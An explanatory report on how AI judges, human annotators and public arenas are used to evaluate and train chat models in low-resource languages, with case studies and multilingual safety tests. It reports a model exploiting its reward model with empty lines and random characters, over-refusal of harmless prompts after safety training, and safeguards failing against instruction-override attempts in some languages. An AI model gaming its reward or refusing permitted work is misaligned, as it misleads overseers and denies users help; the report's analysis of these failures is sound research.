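*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four openly available AI judges with nine kinds of instructions in 27 languages, including Hausa. The judges produced more than a million scores on a scale from 1 to 5, mostly for correct, human-written answers. In translation tasks, the ranking of instructions by score was partly similar across judges for well-resourced languages, with a rank correlation of 0.46. For low-resource languages the correlation was 0.04, so advice about prompting one judge was of almost no use for another.

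Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the instructions from English into the language of the answer raised the average score given by Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average given by Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. In Yoruba, one judge's score fell by 2.16 points, more than half the scale. Gemma's rise may have little to do with language, because it gave unusually low scores with the plainest English instructions and higher scores with every other kind. Even with the best instructions, the judges' scores for translations and summaries had an overall correlation of only 0.48 with people's scores. They did not test judgments of harm.

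The effect of such shifts depends on how a developer uses the scores. The Norwegian method compares each answer only with seven others to the same prompt, so adding a point to all eight doesn't change their ranking. But if a developer uses a fixed threshold, such as blocking every answer that scores below 4 for safety, a judge that scores one point higher in Hausa than in English could let through answers that would be blocked in English.

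*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that a method for making a judge's verdicts more consistent across language versions of an item also made them more accurate. A simple vote across the languages was unreliable, and on two tests it did worse than the unmodified judge. Newer models may also do better, since the judges that Wiyono, Watts and Mehrabi and their colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. But comparing verdicts across languages can't reveal an error that a judge makes in all of them, such as not knowing that a local product is poisonous.

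### Who checks the judge

Developers who use an AI judge because they have too few Hausa-speaking nurses still need such nurses to check whether the judge can be trusted with medical questions in Hausa, so the argument for using the judge seems circular.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges and found that eight made no comparison with human or other reference labels. Three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages. One of the three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the languages the model covers. Another 23 papers checked the judge in at least one language, but not always in the languages that most needed it. For example, one team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey also cites a study of nine languages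 in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed. This tendency was strongest in low-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet, so a check in English would not have uncovered the pattern.

The usual reply, which the survey also recommends, is to have people check a small sample. Checking a judge takes far fewer human judgments than replacing it. A hundred steps of the Norwegian training, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, require over 100,000 scores. If a judge is right about three quarters of the time, 300 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about five percentage points. At three minutes each, they would take 15 of the nurses' 40 hours. The Norwegian students' 1,500 comparisons cost at most about 24,000 kroner in wages, roughly $2,300. All 90,000 judgments for PARIKSHA would have cost about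 $11,000 at 10 rupees per item.

A sample of 300 comparisons will reveal a common error, such as the judge often preferring answers in translated-sounding Hausa. Rare and serious errors need a different kind of sample. Suppose 2% of the chat model's answers to medical questions recommend an overdose. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about six overdoses, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 20, the nurses would have to see it catch 60 in a row. They would need to read about 3,000 randomly sampled answers to find that many, which would take 150 hours.

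Planting errors in correct answers would be much quicker, and the nurses should be able to plant 60 within the 40 hours. But they would have to think of the right errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot than those a chat model makes. For example, a judge might catch every dose that is ten times too high but miss a dosing error that depends on the size of a kitchen spoon.

The sample also goes out of date during training. Because of reward hacking, a judge that was 75% accurate on early answers may be less accurate on later ones, so the nurses should save some of their hours for answers from late in training. They also have to check the AI judge on the same kind of judgment that the developer wants it to take over. The Norwegian students were well qualified to judge fluency, but their results don't show whether an AI judge can assess doses correctly.

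If the judge fails the check, the developer still has no good source of labels. The developer could put the measured error rate into the corrected DPO loss by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, but that only compensates for random mistakes. Another option is to use the judge only for the kinds of prompts it judged well and give the rest to the nurses. If no Hausa-speaking nurses are available, a lay speaker and a doctor could check the judge together, since they would have time to discuss each answer in a sample of a few hundred.

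## Case reports: Icelandic, Basque, Singlish and French

Organisations in Iceland, the Basque Country, Singapore and France have tried using volunteers, an attorney, a public vote and other AI models to judge chat models' answers in local languages.

### Forty volunteers for GPT-4

In spring 2022 Iceland's president and several ministers visited the United States and met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Icelandic was the first language other than English to have its own project in the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, 40 volunteers had spent "the past few weeks" training GPT-4 on behalf of Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

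OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how a volunteer entered a prompt, GPT-4 wrote four answers, and the volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. This gives more information than an ordinary comparison, because the edit shows what was still wrong with the chosen answer. OpenAI calls the process RLHF, but doesn't say whether it trained a reward model on the choices or trained GPT-4 to imitate the edited answers.

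OpenAI also claims that RLHF "produces results with just 100 examples", and contrasts this with Miðeind's earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, which had disappointing results. But GPT-4 was already a much stronger model, so the contrast is weak evidence of how many examples a language needs. A hundred examples would also be only two or three per volunteer, and the volunteers presumably produced far more over weeks of work. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples they produced or test scores from before and after the training.

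Its sample answers don't settle the question either. GPT-3 gave a made-up Icelandic name for Donald Duck, ChatGPT gave his English name as the Icelandic one, and GPT-4 gave the correct name, Andrés Önd. But the samples include no answer from GPT-4 before the volunteers' work, so it might have answered correctly without their help.

GPT-4 still made errors in Icelandic after one round of training. When asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in prams, it gave an understandable answer with several wrong word endings and a misspelling. OpenAI printed a corrected version beside it, but the corrector seems to have missed a phrase that the English translation renders as "enough dressed". The volunteers' task was to teach grammar and cultural knowledge, so the project is not evidence that GPT-4 became safer in Icelandic.

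### An attorney and 25 court rulings

Harðarson and colleagues trained two models to summarise Icelandic court rulings for lawyers. One was GPT-SW3, a small model built for the Nordic languages, and the other was a version of Llama 2 five times its size that had been trained mostly on English. The team first trained both models on thousands of rulings and fine-tuned them to imitate about 2,000 summaries by lawyers. They then applied DPO to both, but RLHF only to GPT-SW3 because RLHF needed so much computing power.

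It is unclear whose preferences the models learned. To write the summaries for the preference pairs, the team chose the model with the best ROUGE score, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. They don't say who or what then picked the better summary in each pair. The only expert judgments they describe came after training, so we can't tell from this case what happens when a model learns from an attorney's choices. The team suggests that future projects collect expert judgments earlier, but expects the cost to be a problem.

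An attorney with more than five years' experience ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings and scored each summary out of five for its Icelandic and its legal accuracy.

| Model | ROUGE-1 score | Average rank (1 is best) | Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, imitation then RLHF | 0.269 | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3, imitation only | 0.283 | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| Llama 2, imitation then DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
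| Llama 2, imitation only | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| GPT-SW3, imitation then DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
| Summaries by lawyers | | | 4.96 | 4.80 |

The attorney ranked the models in almost the reverse of the automatic order. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have picked GPT-SW3 with DPO, which the attorney liked least. It was the only model that ever got full marks for legal accuracy, but it often got 1 or 2, and Harðarson and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted.

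RLHF's first place means much less. Its lead of 0.16 in average rank amounts to four places over 25 rulings, so a different ranking on a single ruling could have erased it. The attorney also gave the RLHF model slightly lower scores for Icelandic and legal accuracy than the version without preference training. The two models may hardly have differed, because the RLHF model learned very slowly once the team had stopped it from exploiting the reward model with empty lines and random characters.

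If the attorney had ranked the summaries at random, the difference between two models' average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.45. The gap of 1.48 between first and last is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it could still reflect one attorney's taste. Two other legal experts ranked the summaries of the first five rulings. On those five, their average order differed from the attorney's only in the last two places, and GPT-SW3 without preference training came first in both.

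According to the paper's abstract, preference training improves legal accuracy. But by the attorney's scores, only one of the three preference-trained models improved, Llama 2 with DPO, and both versions of GPT-SW3 got worse.

The separate scores also show how much fluency and accuracy can differ. GPT-SW3 wrote good Icelandic, but the models confused the parties to a case, and one wrote in a summary that the Supreme Court had both dismissed a case and refused to dismiss it. A lay reader could notice that contradiction. The models also frequently left out statutes that had decided the outcome, which only someone who knew the law or read the whole ruling would notice.

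### A public vote in Basque

Researchers at the University of the Basque Country asked the public instead. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in 14 days, an average of seven to eight each. They voted in an arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two chatbots and choose between them. By contrast, Corral and colleagues relied on one reader for their experiment with translated Basque preference pairs.

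Anyone aged 14 or over could take part, whatever their level of Basque, after registering their education and proficiency. Most participants reported at least a bachelor's degree and a high or native level of Basque. The organisers offered prizes based on how active people were, which brought in more votes but also attracted people who voted carelessly to win. The team used automatic rules and manual review to ban those it caught, but doesn't report how many it banned.

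Participants answered one question about content and another about language, and could declare a tie on either. If the two answers conflicted, they answered a third question about which chatbot was better overall. The votes therefore record content and language judgments separately, while an ordinary preference pair combines them.

The team's largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with extra training on Basque text, scored 1,083 for language, compared with 1,093 for GPT-4o and 1,082 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differences are within the margin of error. On content it scored 1,127, clearly behind GPT-4o at 1,183. The overall vote alone would have shown that the model trailed GPT-4o, but not that the problem was mainly in the content.

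The votes ranked 21 chatbots. Eighteen were small versions of Llama 3.1, and the team had trained 17 of those on different mixtures of Basque text and example instructions. Meta's own small chat model scored 722 overall. Training it on Basque text raised the score to 942, and adding instructions in Basque and English raised it to 1,050. Because the team varied one part of the training data at a time, this is much better evidence about training data than anything in the Icelandic cases. The ranking also had a correlation above 0.8 with the models' average scores on automatic tests in Basque. The agreement was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English.

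Sainz and colleagues published the votes as the first Basque preference dataset but did not train any model on them. The arena therefore shows that speakers of a small language can provide thousands of preferences in two weeks, but not that those preferences improve a model. People voted on answers to their own prompts, so two participants would rarely have judged the same pair, and the team reports no figure for agreement among voters.

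Three members of the team judged safety using 50 prompts, apparently 25 dangerous and 25 harmless. Meta's small model gave unsafe answers to two of the dangerous prompts in Basque, and a version with extra Basque training gave unsafe answers to six. The team attributes the original model's better result to poor comprehension, since it often answered incoherently. In the 70-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers fell from five to one with the extra training. With so few prompts, either change could be due to chance.

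### Singlish without pairs

The Singaporean project, *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), used a training method that doesn't need preference pairs. The researchers, most of whom work for the government's technology agency, GovTech, tried to make a chat model less toxic in Singlish, an English creole with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some Singlish insults are hard for outsiders to recognise. One slur for Indian nationals is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India.

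The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The annotator marks a single answer as good or bad. With r for the answer's log-ratio, as in DPO, and equal weight on good and bad answers, the losses are

good answer: 1 − σ( β × (r − z₀) )

bad answer: 1 − σ( β × (z₀ − r) )

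The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. Training raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. Its effect on an answer shrinks as the log-ratio moves far above z₀ for a good answer or far below it for a bad one.

In the Hausa example, the careful answer had a log-ratio of +2 and the overdose answer had −3. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 1, the careful answer, marked good, has a loss of 0.48, and the overdose answer, marked bad, has a loss of 0.40. Neither calculation uses the other answer, so a nurse can provide a usable label after seeing only one. If both answers recommend overdoses, she can mark both as bad, which a preference pair cannot record.

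However, no Singlish speaker judged the answers that Lim and colleagues used for training. The prompts were based on posts from Singaporean internet forums, which Foo and Khoo (2024) had collected for *LionGuard*. Three language models had labelled the posts as safe or unsafe, and Foo and Khoo's team had labelled 200 deliberately hard posts itself as a check. Lim and colleagues inserted the posts into prompt templates, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. GPT-4o then wrote refusals to the unsafe prompts, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. These refusals counted as good answers, and the original model's replies to the same prompts counted as bad ones. For safe prompts, the original model's replies counted as good.

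The starting model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The table gives results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts that the team had kept out of training.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Imitation of good answers | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
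| Imitation, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Imitation, then KTO without the safe prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the toxicity figures don't support it. With imitation and KTO, toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The lowest rate in any of the team's experiments, 5.1%, would be a reduction of 90%. The 99% figure seems to come from the share of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%, a drop of more than 99%.

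Software made all these measurements. LionGuard, a classifier that Foo and Khoo trained on their machine-labelled posts, labelled answers as toxic, while another classifier and a search for openings such as "I can't" identified refusals. If 99.6% of the answers were labelled as refusals and 8.7% as toxic, at least 8.3%, or more than 1,000 answers, must have been labelled as both. Some refusals may have repeated the offensive post, or some answers may have opened like a refusal and then complied. A Singlish speaker could have found out which by reading a few dozen of them, but Lim and colleagues report no human check of the answers.

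The model may also have learned to recognise unsafe prompts by their templates. The team wrote 21 templates but removed 10 from the safe prompts because they often led to toxic answers even with a harmless post. In training, those 10 templates therefore appeared only with unsafe posts. If the test prompts were built the same way, a model could recognise the template and refuse without understanding the Singlish.

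Imitation alone brought most of the improvement, and KTO added about one percentage point. KTO's advantage over DPO was that the model refused far fewer safe prompts, but this came from including safe prompts in the KTO training data. Without them, the model refused even more safe prompts than it did after DPO. Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO suits languages with little data because it can learn from single answers. That is reasonable, but a developer could also make DPO pairs from the safe prompts, with the original reply as the chosen answer and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. Lim and colleagues didn't test this.

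### A government website in French

France has paid for the largest of these collections, compar:IA, a public arena that the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run. It opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. French is not a low-resource language, but it accounts for only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a well-known open collection.

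Visitors don't need an account. They enter any prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, vote, and then learn the models' names and roughly how much energy the answers used. They get free access to 104 models but no payment or prizes. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the organisers expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme. Its use in education probably explains why science, technology and education are the most common subjects.

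The site doesn't collect visitors' age, occupation or education. If a pharmacist and a 15-year-old both vote on an answer about paracetamol, the dataset doesn't show which vote is whose. More than 26,000 prompts concern health, wellness or medicine, but developers can't select the votes of people with medical training. Termignon and colleagues also acknowledge that some visitors may vote without reading both answers. Without accounts, a developer can't tell how often a particular person does this or whether a few people cast many of the votes.

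The organisers may publish any prompt. They believe this makes users reluctant to enter confidential questions from work, so the dataset has little on law, healthcare and administration. They also leave out every conversation in which a language model detects personal data, about 5% of the total.

Developers also can't train on all of the remaining data. The ministry publishes it under an open licence, but answers from proprietary models and some open ones are available only for analysis and evaluation. This matters for DPO, which trains on the text of both answers in a pair. In a survey about how people had used the data, about a third of the 25 respondents had trained models with it, but Termignon and colleagues don't report whether those models improved.

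They are considering specialised arenas for regulated professions, with selected participants and restricted access to the data. Such an arena could verify that a voter is a nurse, but it would lose the anonymity and ease of entry that brought in so many votes. They have begun expanding to other languages, starting with Danish, and aim to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes per language.

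### The missing comparisons

All five projects lack the comparison that would isolate the effect of their annotators' judgments on a model.

| Case | Who judged the answers | Use of the judgments | Comparison that would isolate their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic, GPT-4 | 40 volunteers | Training | GPT-4 with and without the volunteers' data |
| Icelandic, court rulings | Unknown for training; three legal experts afterwards | Training and evaluation | Pairs labelled by attorneys and the same pairs labelled by ROUGE |
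| Basque | About 1,680 members of the public | Ranking chatbots | The same model with and without training on the votes |
| Singlish | Nobody; AI models supplied the labels | Training and evaluation | Answers labelled by Singlish speakers and the same answers labelled by AI |
| French | Anonymous visitors | Ranking chatbots; open data | Training on votes from the public and on as many from professionals |

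The Basque and Singaporean teams compared training methods under controlled conditions, so their conclusions about Basque text and safe prompts are fairly sound. But neither team varied who judged the answers or how many judges there were.

The cases are also a poor guide to what projects in a typical small language can expect. Four of the five projects had government support, and the GPT-4 project followed a meeting between Iceland's president and the head of OpenAI. Projects that found too few volunteers are less likely to publish a report, so these cases probably make recruitment look easier than it is. Still, the Basque result suggests that a project can attract voters even in a language with few speakers. The Basque arena collected about 920 votes a day, while compar:IA has averaged roughly 520. Prizes and a two-week campaign surely helped, and nobody has shown that Basque speakers would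 keep up that pace for a year.

Open recruitment worked for general questions in both languages, but neither arena specifically recruited people who could recognise a dangerous answer. The Icelandic court project used experts, but could get rankings of only 25 rulings from one attorney and five from two others.

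## How released models behave in languages with few annotators

Developers seldom reveal whether anyone judged Hausa answers while they were training a chat model. But anyone with access to the finished model can ask it the same questions in English and Hausa and compare the answers. If a shortage of annotators makes models less safe or less useful, their answers should be worse in languages with few annotators. Worse answers wouldn't prove that the shortage was the cause, because those languages usually also have less text for a model to learn from.

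Most research on the safety of language models doesn't compare how they behave across languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. It found that English dominated them and that its lead was growing, even over languages with plenty of data. Of developers' reports on 24 leading models, only five describe both safety training and red-teaming in several languages. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for classifying content under a written policy. The multilingual section of its technical report gives results from a translated general-knowledge test in 14 languages, which doesn't measure how well the model recognises harmful text in any of them.

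Yong and colleagues also warn that averages hide the languages in which a model performs worst. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests in each of nine languages and 30% in a tenth, its average is 4.8%.

In their August 2026 review of 50 studies, Lemofouet and colleagues list four causes of weak safety in low-resource languages: too little native preference data, uneven coverage in pretraining, poor transfer of what a model has learned about safety, and tests that ignore local culture. They report that several studies treat pretraining as the main bottleneck. The list summarises what researchers believe, and the review did not test it. The review also repeats the Singlish project's doubtful claim of a 99% reduction in toxicity. It describes only three benchmarks for African languages. One tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another is based on safety policies,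 and the third mostly concerns truthfulness.

### Two opposite failures

When a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a child, a model can fail by recommending an overdose or by refusing to answer and leaving the parent to guess. A developer can reduce either failure by making the other more common, as the Singlish project did when DPO training made its model refuse a quarter of safe prompts.

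*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that safety tests often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure when a model writes a language badly. The paper also criticises tests that count only refusals, because they miss answers that go along with a user's dangerous assumption.

### Two models in ten languages

AI safety institutes and other public offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. This was one of the few tests in which people made the final decision on whether an answer was harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, whose results first appeared in June 2025.

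The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Annotators marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable (the report doesn't reveal which model is which). The share was slightly lower in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15%. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them. On those prompts, only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

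The models sometimes gave safer answers in other languages than in English. On privacy, the best other language outperformed English by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Canada's reviewers found unacceptable answers no more often in Cantonese than in English, though they tested only privacy and intellectual property.

Some answers were too incoherent to count as safe or unsafe, so the institutes introduced a "not applicable" label for them. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was a certain woman's biological parent. The model replied with an incomprehensible passage about the film industry, then switched to English and wrote about where the actress Reese Witherspoon lives. The answer revealed nothing private about the man, but it doesn't show that the model protects privacy in Telugu. Incoherent answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the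 better-resourced languages.

The institutes also compared their annotators with an AI judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili, so the judge's reliability did not depend only on how much data a language has. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement was at least as large as the gap between English and the other languages, so an AI judge working alone could have hidden that gap or created one.

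The human labels have weaknesses too. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's reviewers translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts useless as tests. A shortage of annotators can affect both how a model is trained and how its safety is measured. In a later exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two AI judges instead of one and again had people check them.

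### Stereotypes from nine countries

In November and December 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to find region-specific harms, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Participants tried to make chat models produce stereotypes in the languages of their own region.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). They drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, including biases about geography, ethnicity and gender. Socio-economic biases were particularly prominent in languages other than English (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025).

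The exercise shows that local people can find harms that a translated test would miss. But the count of 1,000 successes depends on how many attempts people made, so it is not a failure rate. Testing for stereotypes is also a poor way to predict whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in the same language.

### What safety training does to harmless questions

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, studied the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests. They took 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running Python program, and had GPT-4o translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They tested four open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B.

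Yoon and colleagues compared each model with an altered copy to isolate the effect of safety training. The copy's makers had found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then removed it from the model's weights, so the copy seldom refuses. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful of the two versions' answers. Yoon and colleagues call the altered copy's win rate the safety cost. At 50%, the two versions are equally helpful.

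The table shows the reduction in safety in three experiments. The first column averages results for three of the models, apparently all but Qwen3, on half of the prompts. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Yoon and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

| Language | Three models, altered copies | Qwen3 32B, altered copy | Qwen3 8B, trained with and without safety data |
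|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 55.6% | 41.5% |
| Korean | 44.3% | Not in this comparison | Excluded |
| Thai | 41.2% | 45.0% | 39.5% |
| Vietnamese | Not in this comparison | 47.0% | 43.8% |
| Arabic | Not in this comparison | 44.1% | 41.4% |

In the first column, the safety penalty is about 13 points higher in Korean than in English and about 10 points higher in Thai. The 4-point difference between Chinese and English is small enough to be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety carries a larger penalty for speakers of other languages than for English speakers.

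But every figure in that column is below 50%, so the judge usually found the ordinary, safety-trained model more helpful than the altered copy, even in Korean, which makes "cost" a misleading name for this result. The benefit was larger for English speakers, possibly because altering the weights damaged English answers more. Yoon and colleagues checked for such damage with general ability tests, and the alteration affected English and other languages equally to within 2 points on average. However, those tests don't measure how helpful an open-ended answer is.

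On the prompts closest to the border of what is dangerous, outright refusals explained most of the loss in helpfulness. On the other two sets, the ordinary model and the altered copy refused about equally often, and their answers differed mainly in how practical or complete they were. For example, a parent might get a friendly reply that advises reading the label and seeing a doctor but leaves out the dose. A test that only counts refusals would miss this problem.

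Most of the other languages also had a smaller safety gain than English, meaning safety training reduced harmful answers by less. Yoon and colleagues call the combination of higher cost and smaller gain a double penalty. But a small gain doesn't always mean the finished model is unsafe. If the altered copy writes poorly in a language, it may give few usable harmful answers to begin with, so there are fewer for safety training to remove.

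Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, losing the most helpfulness on harmless questions in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that largely failed to take effect in the other languages, so their speakers got fuller answers to harmless questions but less protection from harmful ones.

Their own training experiment supports this explanation. They trained two versions of Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 examples, balanced across six languages. One version then received 20,000 ordinary examples in those languages, and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The version with safety data was less helpful in English but more helpful in the four other languages that could be compared. Korean couldn't be compared because the models produced degenerate text. Because both versions had the same pretraining, this is fairly direct evidence that the language of safety data affects a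 model's behaviour. However, the experiment didn't test safety data from native speakers, and it reproduced the Qwen3 exception rather than the pattern in the other three models.

To check the AI judge, Yoon and colleagues recruited three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who judged about 100 pairs apiece. Kappa between volunteer and judge was 0.63 to 0.66. When neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. This is good agreement, but one person can't represent the range of opinion among Korean speakers. Nobody checked the judge in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order, with slightly smaller differences. None of the six languages is as short of text and annotators as Hausa.

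### Insecticide as a health food

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, in Hausa. In separate prompts, Inuwa-Dutse asked the model about the human health benefits of fiya-fiya and shinkafar bera. Fiya-fiya is an insecticide, and shinkafar bera, literally "rat's rice", is a rat poison that contains aluminium phosphide. The model presented both as good to eat. Inuwa-Dutse also surveyed 61 people, 98% of whom knew that the products were toxic. The rest had never heard of them.

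These harms are local, like some in Cohere's Aya data, and the questions showed no hostile intent that a model could have learned to refuse.

Inuwa-Dutse attributes the errors mainly to insufficient safety training in languages like Hausa, and surmises that the model had learned to put fluency ahead of truth. The published answers suggest a simpler cause, which is that the model didn't know the words. It recommended two poisons, fiya-fiya and shinkafar bera, but explained that the first was a village name for moringa leaves and described the second as a locust. When Inuwa-Dutse asked when to plant taliya, which is spaghetti, the model recommended the first half of May. Safety training wouldn't normally cover such a question, so that error points to a lack of knowledge and a tendency to answer anyway.

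Two more prompts could help separate the explanations. A tester could ask in Hausa about cypermethrin, the chemical in fiya-fiya, and in English about "fiya-fiya". If the model warned against the chemical in Hausa but mistook fiya-fiya for a leaf in English, the problem would be vocabulary. If it recommended cypermethrin in Hausa but warned against it in English, its safety training would have failed to carry over to Hausa. Inuwa-Dutse doesn't report either test, or how often the model made these errors across a fixed set of prompts.

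Whatever the cause, almost any Hausa-speaking annotator would have rejected these answers, even without medical training. But one preference pair about fiya-fiya would teach the model little about other unfamiliar local products. Training it on Hausa discussions of insecticides and rat poison might help more.

Results from newer models are more encouraging. Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all released in late 2025, with dangerous requests based on West African scenarios such as online fraud and homemade guns. Across 1,440 evaluations in English and Hausa, they did not find a simple decline in safety in Hausa, and they write that the results "challenge the narrative of the multilingual safety gap". Their prompts had hostile intent, so the study didn't test whether the same models would recognise fiya-fiya.

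### Other explanations for the gap

Besides a shortage of annotators, the strongest alternative explanation for models' worse behavior in these languages is too little pretraining text. Shen and colleagues, for example, attributed the failure of their safety training to pretraining. The usual comparison between English and a low-resource language can't separate the two causes. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 all separated safe from unsafe answers less clearly in lower-resource languages, but either cause could produce that result.

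Languages with plenty of text but little safety data would make a better test. Japanese and Korean have a great deal of text, yet they were among the languages in which the two models' safeguards were weakest in the institutes' exercise. This suggests that a lack of text isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show that a lack of annotators was the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how many Japanese or Korean speakers judged answers for either model, and one of the models officially supported only English.

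Official support for a language reveals little about the data used to train the model. Llama 3.3 officially supports only one of Yoon and colleagues' five translated languages, Thai, and its safety gain in Thai was slightly higher than the general pattern would suggest. They take this as a sign that targeted work on a language helps. Such work could include collecting preference pairs from Thai speakers, adding more Thai text, translating examples or improving filtering.

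Tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, is a weaker explanation for Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues report that text in languages with complex word forms or less common scripts is often split into many small fragments, which makes it harder for a model to represent meaning and refuse reliably. This could contribute to the nonsense in Telugu, which has its own script. Hausa and Kiswahili normally use the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't explain their results, although a model may still split their words into more pieces than English words. None of the tests of released models varied only the tokenization.

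Translated test prompts can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. If a translation turns a dangerous request into a harmless one, a judge who has only the English original may consider a model unsafe for answering it. A translated test also leaves out products like fiya-fiya, so it makes a model look safer than it is.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much translation matters. They used item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Their version estimates how safe a model is in general, how hard a prompt is in any language, how hard a language is for models overall, and how much harder a particular prompt becomes in a particular language. They applied it to 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages.

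The fourth quantity had little correlation with translation quality overall, so poor translation probably doesn't explain most of the gap. But native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused the most extreme values. Mismatches between cultures or concepts also contributed. The values tended to be high in lower-resource languages and for prompts about theft and weapons. The method can locate a problem in one prompt and one language, but it uses no information about training data, so it can't show whether more annotators would have prevented the problem.

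In commercial products, weaker safety outside English may also come from separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, because these filters can fail in other languages too. More Hausa preference pairs would not fix a filter that can't process Hausa. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety comes from the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately.

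### What outsiders cannot separate

According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and when it does, only in a few well-resourced ones. A shortage of annotators could plausibly explain how models behave in other languages, since most languages may have no safety annotators. But the brief gives no figures for any language or developer.

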